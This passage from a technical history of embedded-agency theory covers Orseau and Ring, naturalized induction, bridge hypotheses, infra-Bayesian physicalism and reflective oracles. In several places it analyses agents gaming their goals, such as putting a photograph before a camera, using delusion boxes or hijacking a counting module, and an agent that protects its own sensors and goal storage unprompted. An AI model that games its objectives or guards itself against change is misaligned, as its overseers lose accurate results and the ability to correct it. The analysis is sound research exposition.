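Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's memory at time $t$, and $\Pi^l$ is the set of initial programs of at most $l$ bits. The distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state of the memory given all earlier states, so it represents everything known about how the world works. The utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and the factors $\gamma_t$ set how much each time step counts. The best agent is the initial program with the highest expected total utility.

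This formula has a single maximum, at the start, whereas AIXI's has one for every cycle. After the start, the environment determines what happens to the program. Orseau and Ring concluded that only those who write the first program make a genuine choice, and added that the programmers are part of the environment too.

Suppose there are two candidate programs and ten equally weighted time steps. Program A earns 1 per step, but after each step there is a 20 per cent chance that something overwrites it, and then it earns nothing more. Program B spends part of its time repairing its code, so it earns only 0.7 per step, but its chance of being overwritten after each step is only 2 per cent. An evaluation that assumes both programs survive gives A a total of 10 and B a total of 7. Orseau and Ring's definition includes the risk of overwriting, which lowers A's expected total to about 4.5 and B's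 to about 6.4, so B is the better program.

They illustrated the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern, its "heart", and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. To survive, the agent may have to learn about the gliders and avoid them, perhaps by moving away from its original square.

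The utility function can depend on things other than the agent's own cells, such as the number of live cells in the entire grid, so the framework is not limited to preference solipsism. But the function is part of the definition of the best program, and the program itself need not contain it. The framework specifies which agent the designers should prefer, but not how that agent would represent what they value.

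### The price of generality

Orseau and Ring presented their definition as the first formal measure of intelligence for agents fully embedded in their environment. It covers possibilities that AIXI's formula cannot represent, such as an agent that copies itself or spreads over many computers until it has no clear boundary. Unlike AIXI, the best program under this definition is a finite string that a physical machine could run, but the definition provides no practical way to find it.

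Orseau and Ring's definition also specifies much less than AIXI's formula about how to be intelligent. AIXI's equation specifies how the agent learns, which allowed Hutter to prove his convergence result. Orseau and Ring's definition leaves learning implicit in $\rho$ and the search for $\pi^*$. Whether the best program learns anything depends on the world and the utility function. In an empty Game of Life grid, for example, a heart made of a stable pattern will survive forever without doing anything. Orseau and Ring admitted that they "greatly lack insight into ρ", meaning the universe we live in, and that hiding the cycle of action and observation makes it harder to reason about what an agent does.

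Orseau had heard the complaint that the new framework was too general. He told Muehlhauser that the usual framework can also describe a stone, as an agent that ignores its inputs and always outputs the same value. If the new framework is hard to work with, he said, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world."

In their 2025 paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter grant that the most extreme version of the 2012 framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Their doubt seems justified. Orseau's stone shows that both frameworks can describe unintelligent agents, but only AIXI has a formula that specifies a particular way of learning and planning. The 2012 definition works better as a statement of what the designers of an embedded agent are looking for than as a theory of intelligence.

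### What the critics took from it

The critics knew this work before their best-known posts appeared. Muehlhauser asked Orseau about both the delusion box and the dualism of the agent framework in an interview that MIRI published in September 2013. The first of Bensinger's two posts of March 2014 quotes the delusion-box paper at length in a note. The post's reference list omits the 2012 paper, although that paper comes closer to Bensinger's main complaint.

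Two months later, Fallenstein and Soares did cite the 2012 paper, and called its framework a better fit for the real world than the traditional one. They built on it by asking what happens when the agent itself has to choose its next version. Orseau and Ring had avoided problems of self-reference by ranking the candidate programs from outside. The best program might or might not reason about itself, whichever worked better. An agent that evaluates its own successors cannot rank them from outside, so it may be unable to trust them, which is the Löbian obstacle, or it may trust them too much.

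Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the second danger with the *procrastination paradox*. An agent's goal is for a button to be pressed at some point, no matter when. The agent reasons that it can wait, because its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. An agent that cannot trust its successors' proofs cannot justify waiting this way, so it presses the button immediately.

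To study such agents, Fallenstein and Soares brought back the observations and actions that Orseau and Ring had removed. Their agent makes one observation and takes one action, which also sets the agent's next state. They added a probability that the boundary between agent and environment is about to break down, and a fixed number for the expected utility if it does. The number stands in for everything that might happen to the agent after that.

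## Naturalized induction: the problem stated formally, 2013 to 2015

Orseau and Ring define the best embedded agent using a distribution ρ that represents everything known about how the world works. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) objected that this assumes the knowledge an agent most needs to acquire. An agent outside the world can in principle acquire it by Solomonoff induction, but nobody had defined an equivalent for an agent inside the world. From December 2013, MIRI treated this as a single open problem, called naturalized induction, and traced many earlier objections to AIXI back to it.

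*Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020) describes the goal as a reasoning algorithm that can treat itself, its data and its conclusions as physical things like any others. The page collects five posts that Bensinger wrote in 2013 and 2014, the last two of which are about AIXI and the anvil. He developed the series from notes Yudkowsky had shared on Facebook, so that it would take as little of Yudkowsky's time as possible.

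### Bridge hypotheses

Suppose a robot has a camera pointed at a lamp. The camera sets the voltage in a memory register, and the robot's prediction program reads the register once a second. The program's data are a string of bits, such as 1, 0, 1, 0. One physical hypothesis might be that the lamp flashes every other second and that the voltage is high whenever the lamp is lit. But this hypothesis is about voltages, so it doesn't yet predict any bits. To predict them, the program also needs a statement such as "I receive a 1 when the voltage in this register is high".

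In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger (2013) called such a statement a phenomenological bridge hypothesis, or bridge hypothesis. It links states of the physical world to the reasoner's own sensory data. Like any other hypothesis, it can be wrong, and evidence can count for or against it. The opposite bridge, in which a 1 means low voltage, also fits the robot's bits if the lamp was lit in the other seconds. The robot can test the two by covering the lens. If it knows that a covered camera leaves the voltage low, the original bridge predicts only 0s and the opposite one only 1s.

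Suppose a technician is about to do one of three things: connect the camera to another register and have the program read that one, melt the current register, or overwrite the prediction program. A reasoner with bridge hypotheses can work out that its data will come from the new register in the first case and that it will have no data in the second. If it also has hypotheses about which hardware runs it, it can work out that something else will be reading the register in the third case. A reasoner that has only hypotheses about strings of bits can predict that the 1s will stop after the visit, but it cannot express whether the cause is a dark lamp, a broken register or its own replacement.

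Bensinger's example is an imaginary reasoner called Cai, which has to continue the colour sequence CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY, where the letters stand for cyan, yellow and magenta. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, that each tile is black, white or grey, and that each group of four colours shows the tiles to Cai's south, west, north and east. On one hypothesis, each shade always produces the same colour, but the rules by which tiles change shade need several exceptions. On another, the only rule is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a grey tile to the north looks black to Cai. Both hypotheses fit the sequence so far but predict different colours next.

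The choice between them depends on how heavily complexity counts in each part. Suppose the first hypothesis needs 30 bits for its physics and 5 for its bridge, and the second needs 20 and 12. If every bit counts the same, the totals are 35 and 32, and the second hypothesis has eight times the weight of the first. If bits in the bridge count double, the totals are 40 and 44, and the first has sixteen times the weight of the second.

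Neither the description of the world nor the bridge linking it to experience can hold all the complexity. If bridges can be arbitrarily complex, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, each of whose atoms has its own elaborate link to some experience. If bridges have to be extremely simple, Cai will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its experiences. Designers could avoid the choice by building in one fixed bridge. Bensinger objected that designers don't know for certain how an AI's percepts arise from physics, and that the right bridge may change when the hardware does.

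### Solomonoff induction as the wrong ideal

*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, February 2014) examines what happens when a design leaves such hypotheses out. It begins with the opposite mistake. TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976, once produced a tale in which an ant fell into a river and gravity drowned. The program treated a fall as gravity carrying a character somewhere, so it placed gravity in the river too. Gravity drowned because it couldn't swim and, unlike the ant, had no friends to rescue it.

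The story-writing program TALE-SPIN failed to separate laws of nature from characters, but Bensinger argued that a Solomonoff predictor has the opposite problem, separating its data from the physical world too strictly. People can easily imagine a pill that would erase their memories, but a reasoner that believes Hutter's picture, in which the agent and its environment are two separate Turing machines, has no hypothesis in which anything changes it except through its senses.

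A larger version of Cai shows how the missing hypotheses would help. It is a block of tiles inside a grid, with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right, and its goal is to produce as many grey tiles as possible. If Cai can link its percepts to the sensor tiles, it can infer that losing them would make its beliefs about the grid inaccurate and lead it to produce fewer grey tiles. It therefore protects the sensor, even though no one programmed it to. By the same reasoning, it also protects the tiles that store its goals.

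The thesis of the series is that Solomonoff induction is the wrong ideal for a physical reasoner, even with unlimited computing power. More computing power would let the predictor weigh its hypotheses exactly, but would not add any that describe the predictor itself. If so, approximating Solomonoff induction more closely would not fix the problem. Yudkowsky made the same point in a comment on *Bridge Collapse*, writing that the trouble with AIXI lay in Solomonoff induction itself.

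In the same comment, Yudkowsky gave Hutter and Schmidhuber more credit than he gave most AI designers. He compared them with Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko revised its own rules of thumb. He thought the two were much closer to describing a clean naturalistic AI with unlimited computing power than Eurisko was to AIXI. He worried that a system like Eurisko would modify itself in an ad hoc way and have no stable properties that anyone could specify. Bensinger worried that the cleaner designs would never become intelligent and would meanwhile distract the people best suited to building a safe AI.

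### Solomonoff's problem restated

Soares stated the problem formally in a technical report, which MIRI announced on 22 January 2015 in *New report*. The institute's research agenda came slightly earlier, as a technical report with a 2014 number. Its later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Fallenstein, lists "Realistic World-Models" first among four topics under highly reliable agent designs. The others are decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, which includes the question of how an agent can trust its successors.

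Solomonoff had posed his problem by describing its ideal solution. Soares separated the two, so that he could ask what the problem would be for a different kind of reasoner. A statement of the problem needs a set of possible environments, a way to score predictions in each, and a weight for each environment. For Solomonoff, the environments are all Turing machines $M$ that print bits. If $M_t$ is the bit printed on turn $t$, and $A_t$ is the probability that predictor $A$ gave to a 1, the score in that environment is

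$$S_M(A)=\sum_{t=1}^{\lceil M\rceil} M_t\log A_t+(1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)$$

where $\lceil M\rceil$ is the turn on which $M$ prints its last bit, if it has one. With logarithms to base 2, a predictor loses 0.15 if it gave probability 0.9 to the bit that appears, and 3.32 if it gave it 0.1. The overall score is

$$SI(A)=\sum_M 2^{-\langle M\rangle}S_M(A)$$

where $\langle M\rangle$ is the number of bits needed to specify $M$. Soares noted that the score within an environment may not converge, but he thought it still useful for comparing predictors.

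The scoring ends with the last bit, so a predictor is not penalized for failing to foresee that the bits will end. That is reasonable for an observer of someone else's machine, but for a robot under an anvil, the end of its own observations is the most important thing to predict.

### The agent inside the environment

In the naturalized version of the problem, the environment computes the agent, and each of the three parts becomes an open question.

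The set of environments can no longer be all Turing machines, because almost none of them contain the agent. Soares considered using only those that do, but nobody had a good definition of what it means for a machine to contain, or embed, an algorithm. A definition has to count a pocket calculator as running an addition program but not a stone, even though someone with a sufficiently contrived code book could read the motion of the stone's atoms as the steps of a sum.

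The set also has to include the real universe. Current particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, but physics once seemed Newtonian too. An agent that is supposed to surpass its makers' science shouldn't depend on that science being correct.

Scoring is harder because the agent can change what it will have to predict. It might build a better sensor, or switch off the lamp in front of its camera and then perfectly predict an endless run of 0s. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used the delusion box similarly. A good definition must specify whether either counts as success, and how to score an agent whose boundary with the world moves or whose internals the world has altered.

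The weights should still favour simple worlds, but program length can measure simplicity only if the possible worlds are programs. Soares expected any full answers to be impractical and "almost certainly uncomputable". He wanted them because, like Solomonoff's work, they would provide a standard for judging practical programs.

Solomonoff's method does not solve the problem even when its computation is limited. Suppose an inductor considers only programs of up to 10 bits that run for at most 1,000 steps per turn. Running all of the roughly 1,000 such programs takes about a million steps per turn. Any world that contains the inductor must carry out those steps too, far more than the limit of 1,000 allows. The inductor therefore gives zero probability to every world in which it exists. Raising the limit doesn't help, since the inductor's running time rises with it.

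Such an inductor might still predict well. A program within its limits could describe the room in rough terms and treat the inductor as a warm box. But the theorem that Solomonoff's predictions converge to the truth assumes realizability, which fails here. Soares concluded that an embedded agent has to reason about worlds it cannot compute, and so needs a theory of logical uncertainty. This is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what the agent knows, such as the output of a program it has no time to run. He said no satisfactory theory of this kind existed yet.

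### Acting from inside, and finding the diamonds

The other problem in the report's title, which Soares called the interaction problem, concerns action. He illustrated it with a new version of the HeatingUp game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a very long calculation to reverse a hash. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

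Soares pointed out that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has no environment that represents this game. Suppose two agents send the right code at the same moment, one because it had the code stored and the other after an intensive search. An environment in that measure receives only their actions, which are identical, so it has to reward them equally. In the game, however, the first agent gets ten prizes and the second gets none.

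A naturalized measure would also have to find the agent in its environment and determine what the agent could have done. If a deterministic agent in a deterministic world cracks the box, the question of what would have happened if it had taken a single prize has no clear meaning.

Goals would be a problem even if the boundary between agent and world were clear. An agent scored on whether its video shows smiling faces can do well by putting a photograph in front of the camera. Soares cited a real case of a search process exploiting its surroundings, which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. A genetic search for a circuit that oscillates instead found one that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares therefore wanted to score agents by what happens in the world, which first requires finding the relevant things in a model of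 the world.

Soares called this task ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things a description treats as existing. To avoid disputes about human values, he chose the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which seems completely objective. The score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But a hypothesis about the world is a Turing machine with a history of actions and observations, and nothing in it is labeled "carbon".

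Suppose the designers write a rule that counts carbon atoms in the agent's model, which lists atoms and their bonds. The agent then discovers a more accurate model that stores the values of quantum fields at every point. The new model contains no list of atoms, so the rule returns zero whatever the agent does, even though the diamonds are still there. Soares expected a correct model of reality to contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, just as an atomic model contains something that corresponds to water. But the correspondence may be convoluted and have many borderline cases. Peter de Blanc had published an initial study of such ontology changes in 2011, and Soares considered the problem still open.

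A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* had suggested a way round this problem: give an agent that wants paper clips a module that recognises and counts them, and heavily penalise any future in which the agent cannot prove that the module is intact. Another commenter replied that the agent might hijack the module's inputs. An intact module would still report paper clips when shown a picture of them, so the proposal does not solve the problem of the photograph in front of the camera.

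### Objections from the readers

One objection was that AIXI already considers any naturalized inductor someone could write down, because the inductor would be a program and Solomonoff's mixture includes every program. This objection is strong for passive forecasting. If the inductor is a computable forecaster that takes 1,000 bits to describe, Solomonoff prediction's total loss is at most 1,000 bits greater than the inductor's, however long the sequence is.

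But that bound assumes that both predictors keep receiving the same sequence, so it doesn't count any advantage a predictor gains by avoiding damage to itself. It also doesn't cover AIXI's decisions. The programs in AIXI's mixture are candidate environments, and a naturalized reasoner among them would only supply predicted percepts. AIXI would still plan as if its own maximisation continued to the end. If the ideal inductor is uncomputable, as Soares expected, it isn't in the mixture.

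A related objection was that AIXI already has bridge hypotheses. A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* proposed that a program that predicts AIXI's percepts could compute $S(t)$, the state of the world at time $t$, and then apply a function $f$ that finds the right machine and reads off its input bits. The commenter called $f$ AIXI's bridge. This seems correct, so the camera and its register pose no difficulty for AIXI as long as they keep working.

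The same commenter reasoned that if $f$ reads the electric field at certain points in space, it still returns values after someone has moved or destroyed the memory at those points. AIXI might then try to control the field there, regardless of what had happened to its actual reward circuit. The commenter thought this resembled human behaviour, and others compared it with writing a will or volunteering for a suicide mission. Yudkowsky agreed with the analysis but doubted that humans go wrong in quite the same way.

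Another reader argued that bridge hypotheses only push the problem back a step, because nothing in them marks one end of the bridge as the self. An AIXI looking through a magnifying glass can learn that the glass inverts the image. It has then learned something like a bridge hypothesis, but it is just as Cartesian as before. *Bridge Collapse* largely grants this point, since one of its versions of Cai has bridge hypotheses but believes that mind and world interact only through a few fixed pathways. To be less Cartesian, an agent needs hypotheses that also cover the hardware that does its reasoning, including the possibility that this hardware stops.

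In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (January 2014), Bensinger admitted that a permanent division between physical hypotheses and bridge hypotheses was risky, partly because designers might penalise complexity wrongly in one of them. But he did not see how to remove the division. A reasoner without percepts has only beliefs that never change, one without hypotheses has no expectations, and one that cannot connect the two never learns from the data it collects. The one possible exception he knew of was UDT, which Dai believed had already solved the problem.

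Some readers doubted that self-knowledge could be the test, since no agent fully understands itself. Bensinger had said as much in a footnote, arguing that a complete self-representation would have to contain a representation of itself, and so on without end. A commenter called this obviously false, because a program can contain its own source code through a standard trick called quining. Others replied that source code does not include the contents of memory. A commenter familiar with MIRI's decision theory workshops allowed that some fixed-point construction might work, but thought an agent with limited resources shouldn't bother with one.

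In practical terms, this objection was that an agent's ignorance of itself needn't be dangerous. No program can in general predict its own output before computing it, so every agent has to treat part of itself as a black box. A commenter argued that a sensible agent would leave alone whatever parts of itself it didn't understand.

The reply was that AIXI has no reason to recognise those parts as its own. In AIXI's model, its chosen action appears on the output wire. The processor that computes the action has no function in that model, but it draws power, gives off heat and could short-circuit the components that carry the reward. An agent with such a model might therefore remove the processor. The danger comes from detailed knowledge of the hardware, since a cruder model that treated the whole computer as one box would give the agent a reason to protect it.

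V_V, the commenter who had defended AIXI in the discussion of Soares's games, doubted that the division between Cartesian and naturalistic reasoners was fundamental. He wrote in a comment on *Bridge Collapse* that people start out as intuitive dualists and, after enough evidence, come to accept that drugs and injuries affect the mind. He expected computable relatives of AIXI to represent themselves easily. Soares's bounded inductor is a counterexample for relatives that search all programs below a limit, but not for every computable learner. Bensinger conceded that Solomonoff induction need not be abandoned if some crude fix made the errors harmless in practice.

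### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Later proposals addressed what it means for a physical world to contain an algorithm. In *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*, Treutlein (2017) drew attention to one that relies on behaviour. Behaviour alone leaves some cases open, since two sorting programs can give the same answers by different steps. The most ambitious attempt was infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel presented in November 2021 as a formal theory of naturalized induction.

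Infra-Bayesian physicalism builds on infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of a person who sees one new bit every day. A hypothesis can describe the even-numbered bits and leave the odd ones completely open. Filan asked why the agent shouldn't just average over the possibilities. One of Kosoy's reasons was that it is unclear how to take such an average in an infinite-dimensional space.

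In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis describes the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs together. An operation called the bridge transform derives from the hypothesis which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical facts depend on what the program outputs. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether a program outputs 0 or 1, but believes that a lamp will be lit if the output is 1 and dark if it is 0. The lamp is then evidence that something in the world runs the program, but it wouldn't be if the agent believed the lamp would be lit either way.

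The agent's own code is one of these programs, so the agent can ask which possible universes run it, and on what inputs. Those inputs are the agent's percepts, so it needs no separate rule about registers or voltages. The theory also changes the diamond problem, because goals now refer to which programs are running, and whether a program is running has an answer under any physics. Designers would still have to express what they want in terms of programs, which is not easy for diamonds.

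The theory needs sets of distributions because ordinary probabilities make the bridge transform useless. An agent certain that 2 + 2 is 4 has no other output to compare with the actual one, so the universe always counts as running that sum. With a single probability distribution, nearly every program counts as running all the time. The agent therefore has to be uncertain about the outputs of programs, including its own future behaviour, without assigning them probabilities. The theory gains a definition of embedding but gives up the single probability distribution on which Solomonoff's theorems rest.

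The original theory also requires an agent's goals to satisfy a monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse. Such an agent could not prefer an empty universe to one that contains only a simulation of someone in agony. Many people would prefer the empty universe, so the theory in this form cannot represent their values.

Kosoy later used infra-Bayesian physicalism in PreDCA, a 2022 proposal for an AI that identifies the agents responsible for its existence and infers their goals from the programs the universe runs. In 2025, Marcus Ogren proposed a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle.

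## Reflective oracles and the grain-of-truth problem

When two AIXIs share a world, neither is in the other's hypothesis class, so the theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth doesn't apply to either of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each might still be able to predict the other using a short program that imitates the other's moves.

In the harder game of Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the coins match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose that both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code. If player 1 is going to show heads and player 2 can predict this, player 2 will show tails. But if player 1 can predict that, it will also show tails, which contradicts the assumption that it shows heads.

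Two programs can't predict each other by running each other's code, because each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will finish, doesn't solve this problem. If both players use one, they are no longer ordinary programs, and the oracle cannot in general predict them.

Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players act at random. If both players show heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing its own policy alone. A combination of policies with this property is a Nash equilibrium. This does not explain why players who start out knowing nothing about each other would arrive at one.

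### A grain of truth

The economists Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave an answer for games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, has beliefs about the others' policies, and plays a best response to those beliefs. If each player gives a positive probability, however small, to the policies the others actually follow, the players eventually predict each other accurately and play something close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer call this condition a grain of truth.

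The condition is hard to meet because a best response to a set of policies often lies outside the set. One family of policies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma does meet it. Each policy cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The family also includes a policy that never defects first. If an opponent will start defecting in round 10, a patient player's best response is to start in round 9, which is also a policy in the family. Whatever weights a patient player gives to these policies, its best response is in the family, so two such players have a grain of truth.

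Adding tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. A player that defects because it expects the opponent to do so may find the opponent still cooperating. It may then want to switch to cooperating, in case it is facing tit for tat, but no policy in the enlarged set defects first and later switches to cooperating.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with the set of all computable policies. A player that gives weight to all of them generally has to be uncomputable to respond optimally, which puts it outside the set, as with AIXI. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Hutter listed it as an open problem in 2009. By then, several proofs had shown that no class could have certain combinations of desirable properties, and the known solutions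 were toy examples like the unforgiving policies.

### What the oracle answers

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The programs can also flip coins, so their outputs may be random. Each question names a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability above $p$. The answer is 1 for yes or 0 for no. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call an oracle $O$ reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every question:

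$$P(T^O(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$P(T^O(x)=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

Here $T^O$ is the program $T$ running with access to the oracle. If $T$ always outputs 0 or 1, the second condition covers exactly the cases where the probability of a 1 is below $p$. The oracle must then answer correctly unless the probability equals $p$, in which case it may give either answer or choose at random.

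Programs that may run forever leave the oracle more freedom. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle has to answer yes for every $p$ below 0.3 and no for every $p$ above 0.5. The original existence proof and later versions place a single cutoff $q$ in between, so the oracle treats $T$ as if it output 1 with probability $q$. This divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, whereas Solomonoff's mixture leaves such probability unassigned and is therefore only a semimeasure.

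A program can estimate $q$ by asking about $p=1/2$, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow $q$ to an interval about 0.001 wide. But no finite number of questions is sure to reveal $q$ exactly, and this restriction keeps the definition consistent.

### A program that does the opposite

A program $M$ can query the oracle about whether $M$ itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $a$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-a$.

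If $a$ were below 1/2, $M$ would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making $a$ equal to 1. If $a$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making $a$ equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so $a$ must be 1/2. $M$ then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the definition allows the oracle to answer randomly.

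The value depends on the question. If $M$ asks about a probability of 0.7 instead, the only consistent oracle answers yes with probability 0.3.

### Why such an oracle exists

A reflective oracle must give consistent answers to every question about every program, however the programs refer to one another. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

Their proof works with two infinite lists of guesses. One list gives the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. Each list then serves to correct the other. For a question about $M$ and $p$, the corrected probability of a yes is 1 if the guess for $M$ is above $p$, 0 if it is below, and any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. For a program, the correction depends on its next step:

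- If the program halts with output 0 or 1, its probability becomes 0 or 1.
- If it flips a coin, its probability becomes the average of the guesses for the two states that may follow.
- If it consults the oracle, its probability becomes the same kind of average, weighted by the guessed probability of each answer.

A pair of lists that needs no correction describes a reflective oracle. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires that any mixture of permitted corrections to a guess also be permitted. It also requires that if a sequence of guesses and their permitted corrections both approach limits, the limiting correction be permitted for the limiting guess.

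The oracle's freedom to randomise meets these requirements. As a program's probability of outputting 1 rises past $p$, the required answer jumps from 0 to 1. Letting the oracle answer 1 with any probability at the jump adds a vertical segment that connects the two pieces of the graph. For the program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer, the falling line $1-a$ crosses the graph at 1/2, in the middle of this segment, and would miss the graph without it.

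### Players as ordinary parts of the world

Classical game theory describes a game by first listing its players. Fallenstein and colleagues objected that players in the real world are physical objects, no more special than rocks or clouds. They used reflective oracles to define agents that don't need such a list.

Each agent has a program $W(a)$ that simulates the world on the assumption that the agent's output is $a$, and a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for each outcome. For two actions, 0 and 1, they define another program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

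$$\frac{u(W(1))-u(W(0))+1}{2}$$

If the world is random, $u$ stands for expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability that $E$ outputs 1 is above 1/2, and takes the answer as its action. Suppose action 0 pays \$20, with a utility of 0.8, and action 1 pays \$15, with a utility of 0.6. $E$ outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the \$20.

The simulated world can contain other agents of the same kind, because each makes only one call to the oracle and so always finishes. In Matching Pennies, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the two players show heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. The formula gives $s_2$ for player 1 and $1-s_1$ for player 2, so player 1 has to show heads if $s_2$ is above 1/2, and player 2 if $s_1$ is below 1/2. The only consistent solution is that both probabilities are 1/2, with all of the players'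 randomness coming from the oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

The theorem also applies to Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge. An agent facing its exact copy can now represent the copy perfectly. But the agent uses causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, so it still treats the copy's move as fixed. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so both players defect whichever reflective oracle they use.

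### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) applied the idea to learning in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. In their slides for a conference talk that July, they called AIXI's inability to represent equally powerful systems "a pretty fundamental flaw" in the closest thing anyone had to a definition of optimal learning.

Their remedy was to replace the ordinary programs in the mixture with programs that can consult a reflective oracle. The reflective predictor queries the oracle about each hypothesis and gets a probability even for programs that never finish. A program with access to the oracle can therefore carry out the whole calculation, which makes the predictor one of its own hypotheses. Reflective AIXI plans with this mixture, as AIXI plans with Solomonoff's.

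The inequality behind Solomonoff's guarantee then covers worlds that contain equally powerful agents. Suppose a game and a second reflective AIXI together take 200 bits to describe. This combination has a weight of about $2^{-200}$ in the first agent's mixture, so the first agent's total logarithmic loss is at most about 200 bits more than that of a predictor given the second agent's design from the start. Two ordinary AIXIs have no such bound, because neither one's mixture includes the other.

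The 2015 paper, however, stated without proof that a program with access to the oracle can also compute an optimal policy. The two camps then worked together to prove this and apply it to the grain-of-truth problem.

### An oracle that a program can approximate

Jan Leike was a doctoral student in Hutter's group at the Australian National University, and his co-authors Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein worked at MIRI. In their 2016 paper, they used reflective oracles, the critics' device, to solve the grain-of-truth problem from Hutter's list, and they thanked Hutter for his comments. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the longer proofs.

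The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but not how to build one. If no procedure could even approximate such an oracle, reflective AIXI would be much less useful as a standard. So Leike and colleagues first proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a procedure can approximate it in the limit.

Their procedure numbers all possible questions. At stage $k$, it considers the first $k$ questions and allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checks whether the answers contradict the results so far. If they pass, the procedure extends them to one more question at a finer precision, and if no extension passes, it backtracks. There are finitely many options at each stage and a reflective oracle is known to exist, so the procedure backtracks only finitely often at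 any given stage. The answers eventually settle, though nobody can tell when.

This is far from a practical algorithm. At stage 10 there are already about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers, and the procedure would have to reach much later stages to answer questions about a useful agent.

The result still compares well with what universal-AI researchers knew about AIXI. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) had proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, and that only a version that may fall slightly short of the best expected reward is. One obstacle is that when two actions have exactly equal values, a program that estimates both may keep reversing their ranking and never settle on a choice. A reflective agent instead compares the actions by asking the oracle whether a probability is above 1/2. When the actions tie, the oracle may give any answer, and any answer is optimal.

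Leike and colleagues used these pieces to solve the grain-of-truth problem for a very large class of policies. The class contains every computable policy. If a program can approximate a prior over the class from below, the class also contains the optimal policy for that prior. A reflective AIXI can therefore share a world with equally powerful agents and still have the true environment among its hypotheses.

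### Agents that never find out

A grain of truth does not guarantee good play if the agents also have to learn what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two reflective Bayesian agents, which maximise expected reward under their beliefs as AIXI does, play Matching Pennies without knowing that this is the game. Agent 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails and agent 2 always shows heads, so agent 1 wins two rounds in three. Either agent could win every round by changing its policy while the other kept to its own, so their policies are far from an equilibrium.

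They carry on because of their priors. Each gives a high probability to a "hell" in which any departure from its present policy brings zero reward forever. Agent 2 earns 1/3 per round on average. If it gives hell a probability of 90 per cent, it expects at most 0.1 per round from a departure, so it never tries one. Its experience cannot count against hell, because hell predicts the same percepts as the true environment for as long as the agent keeps to that policy. Having the true environment among its hypotheses does not change what the agent does.

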